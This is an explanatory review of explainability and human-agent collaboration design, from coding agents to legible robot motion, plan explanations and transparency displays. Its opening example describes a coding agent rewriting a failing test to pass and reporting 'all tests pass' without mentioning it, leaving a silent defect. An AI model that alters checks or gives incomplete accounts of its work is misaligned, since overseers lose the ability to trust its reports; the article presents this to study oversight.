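# Explainability and collaboration design for autonomous AI agents

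## What it takes to work with an autonomous agent

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code, browsing the web or driving a car. People do not supervise every action it takes, but someone is still responsible for the outcome, such as the programmer who releases the code or the physician who signs off on the diagnosis. Explainability here means giving those people an accurate idea of what the agent has done, why, and what it is about to do. Collaboration design means deciding who plans, who may interrupt, which actions need permission and who checks the result. Engineers and psychologists worked on both problems long before language models existed, mostly in cockpits, industrial plants and robotics, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

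### The agent loop

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent the goal of fixing a bug that makes invoices for German customers show the month before the day. The language model at the agent's core first writes a short plan: find the code that formats dates, change it, and run the tests. It then outputs a tool call, which is a single action such as searching the project, editing a file or running a command. The model cannot execute the call itself, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, does this and returns the result as text. The harness also enforces any rules the developer has set. The model reads the result and outputs the next tool call, repeating this until it writes a closing message instead. In this example, the agent finds a date function that several parts of the program share, edits it and runs the tests. One test fails, so the agent rewrites it to expect the new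 format and runs everything again. All tests pass after about fifteen tool calls.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe the same arrangement more generally: the language model handles comprehension and planning, and the agent built around it adds perception, memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback. They contrast early assistants, which worked from a snippet of code the programmer pasted in, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can navigate a whole codebase, look up documentation, edit many files and run the code on the user's own machine.

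The loop leaves a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps that a person can inspect, and usually ends with a self-report, a message in which the agent describes what it has done. Some self-reports are false, and others are true but incomplete. "Fixed the date format; all tests pass" would be true of the run above but would omit the rewritten test. Suppose also that a nightly transfer to the accounting software relies on the old date format, and that no test covers the transfer. The fix would then break the transfer and create a silent defect, an error in finished work that the available checks don't detect.

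The developer can guide the agent's work before it is finished. The harness can show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow an action before the agent takes it. The agent can ask a clarifying question when the task leaves something open, such as whether old invoices should change too. The developer can also interrupt the agent to stop or redirect it while it works. Oversight is the work of noticing, judging and correcting what an agent does, and it includes all of this as well as the final check.

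### Three things called explanation

A developer who wants this run explained could be asking for any of three things: why the model gave a particular output, such as the line it wrote into the date function; what the agent did over its fifteen steps, and which of them caused the trouble; or what the agent will do next, while there is still time to stop it.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the agent did or what led it to act. How to test this depends on the question the explanation answers. If it explains a single output, a researcher can change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If it describes a whole run, the developer can compare it with the trace. If it predicts what the agent will do, the developer can compare the prediction with the agent's next step.

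Most explainability research before agents dealt with single outputs. Its standard tools are feature-attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the result. Two common ones are LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the input features. Both suit a system of the form $y = f(x)$, with one input and one output. An agent's run, however, is a chain of steps that succeeds or fails as a whole. At step $t$, the agent starts from internal state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and gets back observation $o_t$, which feeds into the next state $s_{t+1}$.

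*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined how far attribution carries over from the first case to the second. The researchers began with two classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT, and measured how much the ranking of important words changed when they perturbed the inputs. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, logistic regression (in effect a weighted sum of words) scored 0.86. A small neural network scored 0.61, so the reported stability belongs mainly to the simpler model.

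The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks, with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, both from 2025. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded and flagged breaches of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool or keeping a consistent picture of the state of the task. On the airline tasks, inconsistent state tracking was the clearest warning sign. GPT-5 flagged it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, and runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Incorrect tool calls, however, were more common in successful airline runs, perhaps because the agent could recover from them. On the web tasks, the agent succeeded only twice, and GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither success.

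To use attribution in the same setting, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to the model. SHAP ranked the flags sensibly by how much they mattered across all fifty runs, but it could not show where any one run went wrong.

The experiment supports the conclusion less firmly than it may seem to. It applied SHAP to a stand-in model rather than the agent's own, and the stand-in's input contained no information about individual steps, so SHAP could not have found the faulty one. The numbers of runs are small and do not quite match. The flag rates imply 19 failed and 31 successful airline runs, while the paper reports 22 and 28. The experiment also did not test whether a person with a flagged trace could repair an agent faster. The argument about what needs explaining still holds, because even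 a perfectly accurate score for every word behind the edit to the date function would not tell the developer that the agent later rewrote a test.

### Observability, predictability and directability

A trace helps after the fact, but people also need to know what a machine will do next, a need that came up earlier in aviation. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) recall that flight management systems often left airline pilots baffled about what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also describe automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots learn of the problem only when the system nears its limits, and then take over late and unprepared.

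Their remedy starts from how people work together. They argue that joint activity depends on an agreement to cooperate, on participants who can predict and direct one another, and on common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. From this they derive ten challenges for machine design, including that agents must make their status and intentions obvious and help manage everyone's attention. They add that the more a machine adapts to its user, the harder it may become to predict.

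Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) condensed most of the ten challenges into three properties in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people.

- Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to others. It also includes the ability to read such signals.
- Predictability means acting in a way that others can reasonably rely on when they plan their own actions.
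- Directability means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to take direction from them. A command counts, and so does a warning or a suggestion.

The 2004 paper describes observability without using the word. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already named observability and directability as the two properties to design in from the beginning, and had included the ability to see what an agent will do next in observability.

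An agent can have one of the properties and lack another. A live feed of every tool call makes the date-fixing agent observable, but if the harness has no way to pause the run, the developer can only watch it edit the shared function. A fixed rule that the agent never edits tests makes it more predictable without making it more observable. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide enough of each property to support the specific ways the parties depend on each other, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Some of those dependencies are strict, as when a robot cannot open a door. Others involve optional help, such as mentioning that one is running late, and they observe that how teams handle this optional help often separates great teams from good ones.

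### Tools or teammates

All of this work assumes that a machine should become something like a team member. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks this is the wrong aim. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he objects that human teammates and collaborators are very different from computers, which cannot bear responsibility. He prefers the word "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human control. In an earlier essay, also titled *Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), he looks forward to "greater human control of ever-increasing automation". In his view, control and automation can increase together, with the user previewing an action, starting it and then managing its execution.

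*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews the dispute and adds the tool camp's practical worry that designers with a teammate in mind tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. Critics answer that the tool camp relies on overly simple cases, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation. The dispute continues. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), another review, associates the teammate metaphor with unclear responsibility and the "supertool" with control and reliability.

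The most direct reply comes from *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by an expert committee on military AI. The committee argues that a teammate need not be human or an equal, since soldiers and rescuers have long worked with dogs. It also argues that who commands whom doesn't determine whether the parties form a team. Unlike a soldier's map, an AI system can act on its own and take on a role that others depend on, and the need for coordination grows with its abilities. The committee concedes that the systems of 2022 fell well short of good teammates, and it advises against giving them human-like features. Much of this is the committee's judgement, drawn from research on human teams. The report lists as an open question whether models of human or human-animal teams fit human-AI teams.

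The label makes rather little difference to the design of agents. Both camps want people to be able to see the machine's state, anticipate its actions and overrule it. They disagree about whether the machine should ever direct the person. A coding agent that stops to ask whether anything else relies on the old date format is directing its user's attention, and in this example that would have prevented the silent defect. McCarthy also describes a third camp, which drops both labels and measures the joint performance of people and machines. In a 2019 study of predictions in chemistry, one of this camp's few measured successes, chemists alone were right about 66% of the time, the machine alone about 72%, and the two together about 76%.

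### The person left in charge

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and cockpits, describes the difficulties of keeping a person in control. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do the remaining tasks and monitor the automated ones. People monitor badly because their attention to a display on which almost nothing happens fades within about half an hour. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand also lose their manual skill and their working knowledge of its current state, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the task is harder than normal. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. A related danger is over-reliance, or accepting an agent's work or advice when it is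 wrong.

How much a person has to watch an agent depends on the role the design gives them. Scales of automation go back to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operated undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a scale for present-day agents and define each level by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate the scale with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

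| Level | User's role | How the example runs | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it and keeps the data analysis | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks which literature to explore further | Pause, comment and request changes |
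| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the data and the format; it asks only for passwords or a sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the logs or press an emergency off-switch |

Holding everything else constant makes autonomy a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent ranks low on the scale if it has to consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator ranks high if it runs all day unattended. The scale is already used outside research. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts all five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

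The separation holds less well in the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its level. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5, even if its developers built it to ask for approval, so the test measures ability as much as design. The scale is more useful for showing where problems are likely. At level 4, for example, users with little else to do may approve whatever appears, and the researchers leave open how to prevent this.

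### What delegation costs in human time

People spend their effort on different things in each role. Klein and colleagues' tenth challenge is to limit the effort spent on coordination, because signalling, monitoring and staying predictable all take time and can easily become excessive. The account below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Take a task that a developer would finish alone in 60 minutes. Handing it to an agent costs 5 minutes of briefing. Interruptions take another 6, counting both the developer's corrections and the answers to the agent's prompts and questions. Review takes 15. In one case out of five the result needs 40 minutes of repair, so expected repair is 20% of 40, or 8 minutes:

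$$5 + 6 + 15 + (0.20 \times 40) = 34 \text{ minutes}$$

The developer saves 26 minutes on average. Changes to the design move the terms in different directions.

| Design | Briefing | Interruptions | Review | Expected repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 6 | 15 | 20% of 40 = 8 | 34 |
| No approval prompts | 5 | 1 | 15 | 35% of 40 = 14 | 35 |
| Developer and agent agree a plan first | 10 | 3 | 15 | 10% of 40 = 4 | 32 |
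| Developer skims the result | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10% of 40 + 10% of 120 = 16 | 34 |

Dropping the approval prompts saves five minutes of interruptions but adds six minutes of repair, because mistakes that a prompt would have stopped now continue. Agreeing on a plan doubles the briefing time but still saves time overall. In the last row, the quick review misses half of the faults, which take three times as long to fix later and use up the eight minutes saved. The starting point assumes that review catches every fault, which is optimistic because people do miss errors in finished work.

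If a repair takes 40 minutes, an extra minute of questions saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of repair by more than 2.5 percentage points. Briefing, interruptions and review take 26 minutes even when nothing goes wrong, so with these figures a 20-minute job would not be worth delegating. These averages leave out irreversible damage, such as a deleted customer database. For actions that risk such damage, an approval prompt can be worth keeping even if it loses time.

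## Robots and unmanned vehicles that show their intentions

In the 2010s, two research programmes turned the advice to make machines observable and predictable into designs they could test on people. Roboticists worked on behaviour that a bystander can read without a display, first in the path of a single reach and later in the choice of a whole plan. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory designed screens that show an operator what an agent intends and why, without changing the agent's behaviour. This work predates language-model agents, but roboticists still use its definitions, and its experiments measured the drawbacks of readable behaviour.

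### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups while a person waits to see which drink to prepare. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that could make the reach easy to understand. Predictable motion is what observers expect when they already know the goal. Legible motion lets observers who don't know the goal infer it early and with confidence. (This is a narrower sense of "predictable" than Johnson and colleagues'.)

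Both definitions assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. Let $C(\xi)$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, for example its length, and let $V_G(q)$ be the lowest possible cost of getting from point $q$ to goal $G$. The most predictable path is then simply the cheapest one. When the robot has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer gives each possible goal the probability

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{\exp\bigl(-C(\xi_{S\to Q}) - V_G(Q)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-V_G(S)\bigr)}\cdot P(G)$$

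Here $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of $Q$ with the cost of going there directly, so a goal gains probability when the movement so far would be a sensible way to reach it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, which lasts for time $T$:

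$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger at the beginning, when knowing the goal is most useful. Near the end, almost any motion reveals the goal.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the two properties conflict. Two cups stand 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the robot wants the right-hand cup. Each 5 cm of path costs one unit, and both cups seem equally likely at first. The cost of the movement so far is the same whichever cup the robot wants, so it cancels out, and only the remaining distances to the left and right cups, $d_L$ and $d_R$, matter:

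$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(d_L - d_R)/5\bigr)}$$

The straight path to the cup is 41.2 cm long. A bent path that runs diagonally to a point 10 cm forward and 10 cm to the right, then straight ahead, is 44.1 cm long. Both paths take the same time. The score in the last row uses weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three moments.

| Share of the movement completed | P(right), straight path | P(right), bent path |
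|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Weighted legibility score | 0.67 | 0.78 |

A quarter of the way along the straight path, the hand is 30.9 cm from the right cup and 32.5 cm from the left one, so the observer can infer very little about which cup it is reaching for. At the same moment on the bent path, the hand is farther from both cups, at 32.3 cm from the right and 36.8 cm from the left. The observer can rule out the left cup sooner because the bent path is a poor route to it. To provide this early evidence, the robot moves its hand about 7% farther.

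The score does not limit this exaggeration. If the hand first swung out to a point 10 cm forward and 30 cm to the right, the probability there would be 0.94, but the path would be 68 cm long. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the path could depart from what people expect. In their studies with novice users, legibility rose within the limit, but beyond it users found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal. The formula does not predict this drop in confidence, presumably because it assumes the observer considers only the listed goals, whereas a real person may also wonder whether the robot has another goal or has broken down.

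### Legible motion in a shared task

The first studies asked people to watch videos online. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) then tested legible motion in a physical task. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion, and "functional" motion, which merely reaches the goal without collisions. All the reaches took the same time. The comparison relied on the third order, for which two cups stood close together and far from the robot.

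The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. Coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. It was by far the longest with functional motion, though the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible examples of that type. On an earlier order, when the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion because a direct reach already made the goal clear.

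Most of this gain disappeared before the order was complete, and total task time was not significantly shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion. In the videos, some participants identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 participants still preferred legible motion overall, although ratings of trust, safety and fluency did not differ significantly between the two.

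Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, which is wrong by the researchers' definition. Some called it "direct" or "efficient". In an online follow-up, 16 people saw the same motions without having to infer a goal, and they chose the predictable motion as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. People who find a motion helpful seem to come to believe they would have expected it. A designer who relies on ratings alone could easily confuse legibility with predictability.

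Later work has kept the score but changed how robots produce the motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same formula with a generative model of motion instead of a hand-written optimiser. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system of this kind for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for relying on hand-tuned weights. The tea experiment supports the first criticism, because exaggerating the motion did not help when the cups stood apart.

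Robots have more difficulty showing their intentions through motion in crowded scenes. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that one recent planner had been tested only with two evenly spaced objects in an uncluttered scene, and that a formula rather than people judged its legibility. The paper's own trial used human participants and a real robot, and the planners performed significantly differently in cluttered and uncluttered scenes. When a robot's movement cannot settle an ambiguity, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot explicitly yield or ask for clarification.

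Legible motion also doesn't show a supervisor whether the robot needs correcting. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) asked people to supervise a robot that picked up and placed objects. They tended to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to a highly competent robot. Their corrections depended on what they had come to expect of the robot as well as on its current movement.

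### Following the expected plan or explaining a better one

A robot that chooses whole sequences of actions can surprise people in more ways than an arm reaching for a cup. Told to darken a room, it could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, who use this example, call a plan explicable if people can easily see what its steps are for. Their planner looks for the plan $\pi$ that minimises

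$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the plan the person expects and $\text{dist}$ measures how much the two differ. With $\alpha = 0$ the robot takes the cheapest plan, and as $\alpha$ rises it moves towards the expected one. The robot has no direct access to $\pi_H$, so the researchers trained a statistical model on plans in which each step carried a label for the task it appeared to serve, or no label if it made no sense. The share of labelled steps then serves as the measure of explicability.

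In simulations of a rover collecting samples, a planner that took these labels into account produced plans averaging 24.6 steps, compared with 23.1 for an ordinary planner, an increase of about 6.5% that the paper rounds up to 10%. The researchers also had a real robot build towers from light and heavy blocks that looked identical. The most efficient plan could involve working around a heavy block instead of moving it, which looked odd to anyone who didn't know its weight. Thirteen people watched videos of eight such tasks and rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, compared with 6.92 for the most efficient ones. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers had chosen tasks in which the most efficient plan was likely to look strange. The participants were only observers, and the study did not measure whether explicable plans helped them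 perform a task.

The robot can instead keep the cheaper plan and correct the person's mistaken picture of the situation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the idea that a plan looks wrong when the person's model differs from the robot's. A model here means everything the planner works from: the current state, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. An explanation is a set of corrections $E$ to the person's model $M_H$. It is complete if the robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest possible plan in the corrected model, and the ideal is the smallest complete explanation:

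$$\min_E |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, M_H + E) = C^*_{M_H + E}$$

The right-hand side of the condition is the cost of the best plan in the corrected model. The researchers use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, which has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives or it may topple over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck the arm, drive and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the balance problem sees the tucking as a wasted step. Their model is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling them the first fact is enough to make the plan look best. If the robot instead told them only that driving requires a lowered torso, they would expect a separate lowering step and think the plan could not work.

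A minimal explanation can also fail later. If the person learns something else about the robot that makes a different plan look better, the explanation no longer justifies the original plan, even though everything in it was true. A longer kind of explanation remains valid whatever further differences between the models come to light. The robot could also list every difference, which is easy to compute but buries the relevant facts.

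Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner combine the two approaches by minimising

$$|E| + \beta \cdot \bigl(C(\pi, M_R) - C^*_{M_R}\bigr)$$

The first term counts corrections, and the second measures how far the chosen plan's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost in the robot's own model $M_R$. (The paper uses $\alpha$ for this weight too.) The paper tests the method on a search-and-rescue task in which the commander's map predates the disaster. In one case, the route the commander expects is blocked. The robot can take a newly opened passage and explain three changes to the map, or clear rubble from another route, which takes more work but needs only one correction.

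| Kind of plan | Average plan cost | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| The plan the commander expects | 16 | 0 |

If a robot faced these three options, it would take the lowest-cost plan and explain it when $\beta$ was above 0.5, compromise when $\beta$ was between about 0.13 and 0.5, and follow the expected plan below that. The averages come from different sets of problems, so the thresholds are only illustrative. Still, avoiding all explanation nearly tripled the cost of the plan, and a single correction removed most of that increase. Computing the trade-off can be slow. The search took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes in two standard planning problems with ten differences between the models.

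*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study that shares its main title with the 2017 paper, examined whether people explain plans this way themselves. In it, 22 students played the robot and annotated a teammate's faulty map. Those who only had to justify the plan mostly marked every difference. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal explanations of the kind the algorithm produces. However, many in the first group added written comments, and participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

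In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps and judged whether each plan was the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for an error and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The large majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. But participants also asked for one about a third of the time when the robot was already following the best plan on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people not computing optimal plans in their heads. They acknowledge that neither term of the objective counts the person's effort in checking a plan.

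Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a version that finds a single explanation to suit several possible user models when the robot has incomplete information about what the person believes. The standard formulation still assumes that the agent's own model is correct, as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states explicitly. This is a serious limitation for oversight because, if the rescue robot's map is wrong and the commander's is right, the algorithm will still generate a concise argument for adopting the robot's map.

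### Displaying plans, reasons and outcomes

An operator in charge of several drones and ground vehicles cannot watch each one move and infer its goal. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) asked what such an operator's screen should show. Their model, usually shortened to SAT, builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. SAT sorts information about an agent in a similar way.

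- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty in those projections.

For a drone flying to inspect a bridge, a display would show the route on a map at level 1, a note that the drone is avoiding high winds to the north at level 2, and an arrival time with a margin of error at level 3. Displays do not all have to go through the levels in order, since an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

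Chen and colleagues define success by what operators do with the agent's advice, which leaves four main possibilities.

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse, or over-reliance | Proper disuse, if the operator's alternative is right |

A good display should increase both proper use and proper disuse of the agent. It need not make operators trust the agent more, and Chen and colleagues point out that trust should fall when the information shows an agent is unreliable. They also expected more information to increase the operator's workload, because the operator has to read it.

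The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any type. Participants carried out missions by giving orders to a mixed group of vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, the agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. One display showed only basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added level 3 information, including uncertainty. In three missions per block, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

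An operator who accepted every first choice would therefore have been right in five missions out of eight. As the display became more transparent, operators made better decisions about when to accept or reject the first choice, and their trust and their usability ratings for the interface also rose. Response time did not increase, and neither did workload, whether rated by the participants or measured objectively. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier studies extra transparency had slowed responses and increased workload.

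Uncertainty has proved harder to display. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a separate evaluation of a vehicle-management interface built on the same model, found that performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. Participants also relied more on key parts of the interface, which is an improvement only when those parts are right, so the acceptance and rejection rates are more informative than reliance alone. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found no significant differences in situation awareness or workload between levels of transparency in an experiment with a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers.

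*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) systematically reviewed 17 controlled experiments. On the whole, transparency improved situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, at least when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The effects varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. Responding to proposals resembles the approver's role in Feng and colleagues' scale, so the evidence is strongest for a person with a specific plan and time to judge it, and weaker for someone who only monitors an agent.

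### Why the results may not carry over

All of these designs depend on a short list of possibilities. The legibility formula requires a set of goals that the observer already has in mind, such as the cups on a table. When the date-fixing agent from the introduction opens a shared function, it could be pursuing any of dozens of goals, and no detour would make the right one obvious. The operators in Mercado and colleagues' study chose between two plans for a mission whose purpose they knew, but a software agent's user often hasn't decided exactly what the finished work should do.

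The explanations in these studies were also accurate, or at least faithful, by design. A planner that explains why its plan is optimal draws the explanation from the same model it used to plan. In the transparency experiments, designers decided in advance what each display would contain, and participants had outside information that could help them catch the agent's mistakes. A language model's account of its own reasons may not be faithful, and a well-organised display of false reasons could make over-reliance worse. These experiments did not test for that. Users of a software agent can partly compensate by checking its trace.

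The studies were also short and artificial. Most participants in the planning studies were students, and the tea task lasted four orders at a time. *But where are you going*, an Amazon paper about mobile robots in workplaces, notes that most research on robot motion has taken place in laboratories or public spaces and that different factors may dominate in industry. Someone who shares a warehouse with a robot for months will learn its habits, and Dragan, Bauman and colleagues left open whether people eventually come to expect legible motion. If they do, the exaggeration might stop looking odd, or people might no longer need it.

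## Agents that ask questions before acting

A developer asks a coding agent to "add pagination" to a web page that lists 4,000 orders. The agent builds infinite scroll, which loads more orders as the user moves down the page. The code works and passes its tests, but the developer wanted numbered page links because support staff tell customers which page to look at. Legible motion and transparent displays help people understand a machine's intentions. An agent also has to work out what the person wants, either by guessing or by asking.

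### When a question is worth its cost

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated this choice as a decision under uncertainty. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and helped schedule the meetings it mentioned. For each message, LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or go ahead and draft an appointment. It estimated the probability $p$ that the user had the goal $G$ of scheduling something, and chose the option with the highest expected utility. For acting ($A$) and for asking, which Horvitz calls dialog ($D$), these are

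$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(D) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

Acting on a correct guess is usually a little better than asking first, because a question takes time, but acting on a wrong guess is usually much worse.

The developer has already requested pagination, so doing nothing is not an option. Let $p$ now be the probability that the agent has understood the request correctly, $L$ the minutes lost if it hasn't, and $c$ the minutes a question costs. If the answer settles the matter, acting loses $(1-p)L$ minutes on average and asking loses $c$. The agent should therefore ask when

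$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose the agent is 80% sure, a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes, and the developer needs 2 minutes to answer a question. The expected loss from guessing is 20% of 30 minutes, or 6 minutes. That is more than the 2 minutes needed for an answer, so the agent should ask. With these numbers, it should act without asking only when it is more than about 93% sure.

Small changes to the situation can reverse the answer.

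| Situation | Expected loss the question removes | Cost of the question | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% of 30 = 6 | 2 | Ask |
| Developer away for an hour | 6 | 2 + 6 for the delay = 8 | Proceed |
| Answer cuts the risk of error only to 15% | 5% of 30 = 1.5 | 2 | Proceed |
| Agent thinks it is 95% sure but is right 80% of the time | Estimated 1.5, really 6 | 2 | Proceed, wrongly |

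In the second row, a minute of delay counts as a tenth of a minute of work. The agent can shorten the delay by leaving the question for the developer and meanwhile building whatever both designs need, such as the database query that fetches orders in batches.

In the third row, the developer chooses page links, but the agent still doesn't know how many orders to show per page or how to sort them. A question's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, so one that covered all three points and cut the risk to 2% would remove 5.4 minutes of expected loss and be worth asking.

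The last row is the most worrying because the agent applies the rule correctly to a bad estimate. Its overconfidence wastes 4 minutes on average. Underconfidence wastes less time here. An agent that is 97% reliable but believes it is 80% reliable spends 2 minutes on a question that saves 0.9 minutes on average, a net loss of 1.1 minutes.

### Noticing that something is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents can tell when they lack information. They took 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions using only the original issue. When the instructions required them to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the vague issues than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full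 issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

The models did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. When told neutrally that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the vague issues. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked none on 18%, and its needless questions on full issues fell from 8% to 3%. With the same instruction, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on 36% of the full issues, and Llama 3.1 did so on 93%. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good as Sonnet 4 at fixing code, never asked under any instruction. The missing information should have been easy to notice, since the summaries left out code snippets and error messages that real vague issues often contain.

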